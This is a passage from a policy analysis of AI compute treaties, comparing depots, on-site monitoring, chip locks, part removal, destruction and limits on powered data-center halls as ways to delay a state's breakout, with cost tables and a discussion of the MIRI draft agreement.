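Cloud contracts often promise that a cluster will be available for some share of the time. Nanos and colleagues give the example of a 95 percent commitment, which allows 5 percent downtime before the customer gets any credit. In a 30-day month, that is 36 hours, enough to wait a day for a replacement tray. A provider that promised 99 percent would have only 7.2 hours, so it would need the tray already on site.

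Keeping some spares costs much less than downtime. SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* models a cluster of 5,184 GPUs that keeps 0.62 percent of them, or about 32 chips, as idle spares. In its example settings, interruptions waste 12.9 percent of the cluster's capacity at one of the best providers and 27.7 percent at a weaker one. If a depot rule made repairs even slightly slower, the extra downtime could easily cost more than the spares moved off-site. An allowance for on-site spares that is a little too generous therefore costs less than one that is too tight.

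Withdrawing chips raises other contract problems. A customer may have reserved them for years, and a lender holding them as collateral may object to their leaving the building. Most of these disputes would arise because the cap stops the chips from running, but a compulsory move could add disputes over who pays for damage in transit. A national law implementing the agreement could settle that in advance, for instance by making the government insure the chips during transport.

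Repair records may be more sensitive than the racks. A list of replacements would show which manufacturer's chips fail most often, and a list of deliveries would show how fast a company was expanding and perhaps for which customers. Inspectors need serial numbers, locations and dates, but not customers' names or the cause of each fault. In a shared depot, each owner could have its own locked area and see only its own records.

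## Would monitoring, disabling or destroying idle chips work better?

Destroying withdrawn chips would delay a breakout much longer than storing them in a depot would, provided the state couldn't buy replacements. A limit on powered halls would also add months or years. Leaving idle chips in a monitored data center is the cheapest option, but it hardly delays their return to use. Disabling them could add weeks or nothing, depending on the method.

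The table compares these options for the example's 100,000 chips. Except in the last row, it assumes that a hall is ready.

| Option | Delay | Ease of checking | Reversible | Main cost | If the owner seizes the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate depot | A day, plus installation | Easy while monitors can stay | Yes | $34 million in the first year | It must truck and install them |
| Idle in a monitored data center | Hours to days | Easy while monitors can stay | Yes | Inspectors and an unused hall | It can switch them on |
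| Locked | None once someone breaks the lock | Hard | Yes | Developing and fitting the locks | It must break the lock |
| Parts removed | Weeks | Fairly easy | Yes | Labor and storage | It must refit every rack |
| Destroyed | Until replacements arrive | Easy for declared chips | No | $4.3 billion of racks | Nothing is left to seize |
| Limit on powered halls | Three months to over three years | Mixed | Slowly | Perhaps $3 billion of buildings and equipment | It has few places to run them |

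### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 relies on monitoring. Article V covers any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Each state would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find these groups, move them into declared facilities, and register the chips' types, locations and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any group within 12 hours from an international airport. If a state had too many sites to monitor, the agreement's technical body could require it to use fewer.

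Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 partly because few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would also need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft's ceiling for a training run. Three months earlier, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) had described a limit of eight. According to the draft, the limit might have to return to eight, although finding groups of fewer than 100 chips could already be quite difficult.

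At the same rate, the example's full cluster would pass the training ceiling in just over an hour. A single GB200 rack would take about 65 days, and ten racks less than a week. Under a limit this strict, other governments would have to worry as soon as the first few racks returned.

Article V covers crated chips too, because its definition includes chips that are merely in the same place. Seven GB200 chips would be enough to meet that definition. A warehouse full of crated chips would therefore have to be a declared facility, but Article V doesn't require such a facility to be able to run its chips, so a state could probably comply by using a depot.

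However, the authors mostly expect chips to move the other way. Large data centers would stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to send them to a larger data center and use them remotely, and some data centers might need to expand.

START kept most spare missiles away from launchers because missiles do no useful work in peacetime. Scher and colleagues want AI chips to keep running existing models for customers, so the chips need power and cooling. They also think current chips are too insecure for remote monitoring, so inspectors need physical access, which is practical only at a limited number of sites. Gathering the chips would also make it easier for other states to disable them after a violation.

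The draft does cite START as a precedent for separation, but for a different purpose. According to the draft, START kept ICBMs apart from space launch facilities to make monitoring easier, and an AI agreement should try to keep AI chips apart from ordinary computers for the same reason. START's separation was less strict than this suggests, since the treaty allowed spare missiles at space launch facilities.

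Article VII would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors or approved equipment would continuously confirm that the chips stayed off. The article doesn't require owners to unplug or move them. If restarting the chips took three days and other governments noticed within an hour, those governments would have just under three days to respond.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting chips exist might make breakout too quick, but they argue that strong verification, backed by a willingness to enforce the agreement, should be enough. Their argument depends heavily on governments reaching a decision within days.

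### Proposals for a stand-off distance

Koopmanschap and Barten list policies from eight proposals for AI agreements, and none is a storage depot or a minimum distance between stored chips and data centers. Seven of the proposals would keep a register of chip locations and four include kill switches, but only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. A distance rule is at least uncommon, though one could be in the details of a listed proposal, because Koopmanschap and Barten group similar policies together, or in a proposal they didn't include.

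Scher and colleagues considered a different location rule that would have kept data centers away from cities. They left it out because many data centers are already near cities and because other states could probably shut one down without much harm to people nearby.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, includes another location rule. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, explain that the United States might build new data centers in Mongolia, and China in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's new chips without bloodshed if the deal collapsed. This rule would place working chips far from their owner's territory, but it would not keep stored chips away from data center halls.

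### Watching idle chips where they are

Under both main verification studies, owners would account for how they use their chips. In the approach Scher and Thiergart describe, a data center records its chips' work and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. The example's 100,000 chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the owner says they were all idle for a day, someone has to confirm it, or all 2.4 million chip-hours remain unexplained.

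Baker and colleagues suggest comparing an owner's declarations with measurements such as power use. That should work well in a hall where every chip is supposed to be off. The example's chips draw about 190 megawatts when running, so switching on 1 percent of them would add about 1.9 megawatts in a hall where little more than the lights and pumps should be drawing power.

Monitoring idle chips would be much harder if they shared a hall with working ones. If inspectors could estimate the proper power use of a 190-megawatt hall only to within 5 percent, the error could hide 5,000 chips. Idle chips should therefore have their own hall, or at least a separately metered power line.

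This kind of monitoring uses familiar equipment. The MIRI draft quotes the IAEA as saying it uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world. But monitoring chips in place fails badly if the owner expels the inspectors, because the owner can then start using the chips immediately.

Some chips might not need to be idle. Scher and Thiergart describe giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only slow connections to anything else. The owner could still use the group to answer users' questions, but couldn't use it efficiently in a large training run. This could earn back some of the $1.3 billion a year that idleness would cost in the example.

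The size of the group would matter, though. If the 128 chips were GB200s, they could reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling by themselves in about 37 days. Inspectors would still have to check what each group was doing, and better methods of distributed training would make the limit on its outside connections less effective.

### Locks and missing parts

A lock that stopped a chip from running would work wherever the chip was stored. Scher and Thiergart mention an enclosure that destroys the chip inside if it detects tampering. In November 2024, they thought engineers could develop one version of this type of hardware in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on built-in controls and still expected good ones to take two to five years. Less secure versions might be ready within months.

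Chips of the same model would probably have the same lock, so an owner that found a way to break one lock could unlock all 100,000 chips. It might work on the problem for years with a few undeclared chips and no inspector present. Removing parts from the racks avoids this weakness, because the owner would still have to refit all 1,389 racks by hand.

A lock that a rival could operate is also a danger to the owner. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The danger is smaller for chips in storage, because locking an idle chip interrupts nobody's work.

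Removing parts is cruder but easier to check. An inspector can see that a rack has no power units and count the units in another building. In the earlier example, refitting the racks added 28 days. The United States and China might hold each other's parts. This would be safer than holding each other's chips, because a warehouse of power units would add little to either country's computing power.

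The owner might make or buy replacements for a removed part, so the choice of part matters. Ordinary power units are probably easy to copy. The switches inside a GB200 rack are more specialized, and China would find them harder to replace than the United States would. Removing the same part from both countries' racks could therefore delay one country much longer than the other.

### Destroying the chips

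Destroying a chip is the surest way to prevent that chip from being used. Inspectors test that it is genuine and then watch a machine shred it. Afterward there is nothing to guard, and the owner can't undo the result by expelling inspectors or breaking into a warehouse. The MIRI draft would require proof of destruction and generally forbid owners to salvage or resell components.

However, an owner can replace destroyed chips if factories are still making them. This year's estimated sales of 33 million H100-equivalents are about 90,000 a day, so the industry produces as much computing power as the example cluster in under three days. A state would need longer to obtain its share, but probably months rather than years.

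Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states dismantled the chip supply chain as well as the chips. Their draft agreement doesn't require dismantling the supply chain, because they think monitoring can work and that the longer delay doesn't clearly justify this step. The draft would let a council cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include production caps.

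#### Chips that nobody counted

Destruction also depends on knowing how many chips each side had to begin with. Suppose two countries agree to keep a share *k* of their declared chips and destroy the rest, but one of them has *u* hidden chips for every declared one. It ends up with

1 + *u*/*k*

times as many chips as the agreement intended. If it has five hidden chips for every 100 declared, the results are:

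| Share of declared chips kept | Intended number left | Actual number left | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| 1% | 1 | 6 | 500% |

A hidden stock of chips that would be a minor problem after a modest cut would be a serious one after a deep cut. A fairly poor count could therefore be good enough for an agreement to destroy half of each side's chips, but an agreement to destroy nearly all of them would need an excellent count.

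Intelligence agencies might be able to estimate the number of chips with an error of 5 percent, particularly if owners had not started hiding them, but public estimates are much less accurate. SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differ by 50 percent on how many chips Huawei produced in 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of that year. If China declared none of them, it would have 50 hidden units of computing power for every 100 declared. Cutting the declared units by 90 percent would leave it with 60 units in total, six times the intended 10.

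Hidden chips would undermine a depot rule just as much as a destruction rule, since they would be in neither the depot nor the count. But if a country discovers that the other has hidden chips, it can bring its own withdrawn chips back from storage within a month or so, whereas if it had shredded them, it would have to wait for new ones. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee valued stored warheads for much the same reason.

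Shredding a chip is also a bigger economic loss than dismantling a warhead. Surplus warheads have almost no civilian use, apart from the uranium in some of them, while even an old AI chip can do useful work. States would therefore want to destroy their oldest chips first. A quota should be set in H100-equivalents, because a state could meet a quota based on the number of chips by scrapping machines it was about to retire anyway.

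### Limiting powered halls

A limit on powered halls, such as the earlier example's 550 megawatts of halls for 500 megawatts of running chips, would also restrict the use of hidden chips, as long as their owner had no hidden hall. But a limit in megawatts would loosen as chips improved. Google's chips did about 5.6 times as much computing per watt in 2025 as in 2023. After another improvement of that size, the example's 50 spare megawatts could power chips that do the work of nearly 150,000 of today's GB200s, up from about 26,000. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly or slow the development of better chips. The MIRI draft would slow development by restricting research on more efficient designs.

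Reducing the number of halls would also be expensive. Perhaps $3 billion of the example's $8.3 billion capital cost is for buildings, power and cooling rather than racks and their network. An owner could recover some of that by renting the space to ordinary computing businesses, but the reduction would last only if the owner removed the heavy cooling equipment or gave up part of the grid connection.

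American owners would have particular reason to resist. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It lists the electricity grid among the constraints on building more. An American company that gave up a large grid connection might wait years to get it back.

China might recover sooner. A critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, also called *AI 2040*, points out that China produces more electricity, power plants and transformers than the United States. But the Carnegie Endowment finds that data center projects are faster in the United States than in most other countries. It isn't obvious which country would rebuild its halls first, and each would probably suspect that the other would.

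The scenario lets computing power keep growing during the slowdown, which creates a larger version of the stored-chip problem. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the growth at about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down, AI development would restart with far more computing power than when it paused. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power to building large numbers of data centers, and personally guesses that this might often gain 15 to 30 years. A limit on halls would fit such a policy well.

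### The risks of putting chips together

Using fewer storage sites would require fewer inspectors but make each site a more valuable target. If a state withdrew 5 million H100-equivalents, 20 times as many as in the example, the racks would have cost about $86 billion. With five depots, each would hold about $17 billion of equipment, and one fire or missile strike could destroy a fifth of the reserve. With 50 depots, the same event could destroy 2 percent, but inspectors would have ten times as many gates to watch.

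Stored servers would be a target for thieves, since a rack of 18 is worth $3.1 million, or about $170,000 per server. The operator of a working cluster notices a missing server almost at once because a job fails, but a server missing from a sealed rack in a depot might go unnoticed until the next inspection, unless a guard or a camera caught the theft.

The MIRI draft and the AI Futures Project's scenario treat the risk of attack as an advantage. But according to the critique of the scenario, either country could then cripple the other's economy whenever it chose. A country that relied less on AI might even gain by destroying both sides' chips. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a rival's AI project had become dangerous enough to justify an attack. One of the scenario's authors replied that the arrangement would still be a significant improvement on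 the present, and invited suggestions for better rules.

Depots partly avoid this objection because their chips are idle. If a depot were destroyed, its owner would lose a lot of money and its insurance against cheating, but hospitals and banks wouldn't lose any service they were using. A threat to destroy a depot is therefore more believable than a threat to destroy a busy data center.

It might also make both sides jumpier in a crisis. A government that expected an attack on its depots would want to scatter the chips, even if it didn't intend to run them. Trucks leaving a depot would look to its rival just like the start of a breakout, and the rival would have a reason to strike before they got away. Chips in a data center could stay where they were during a crisis, but their owner could switch them on without having to move them first.
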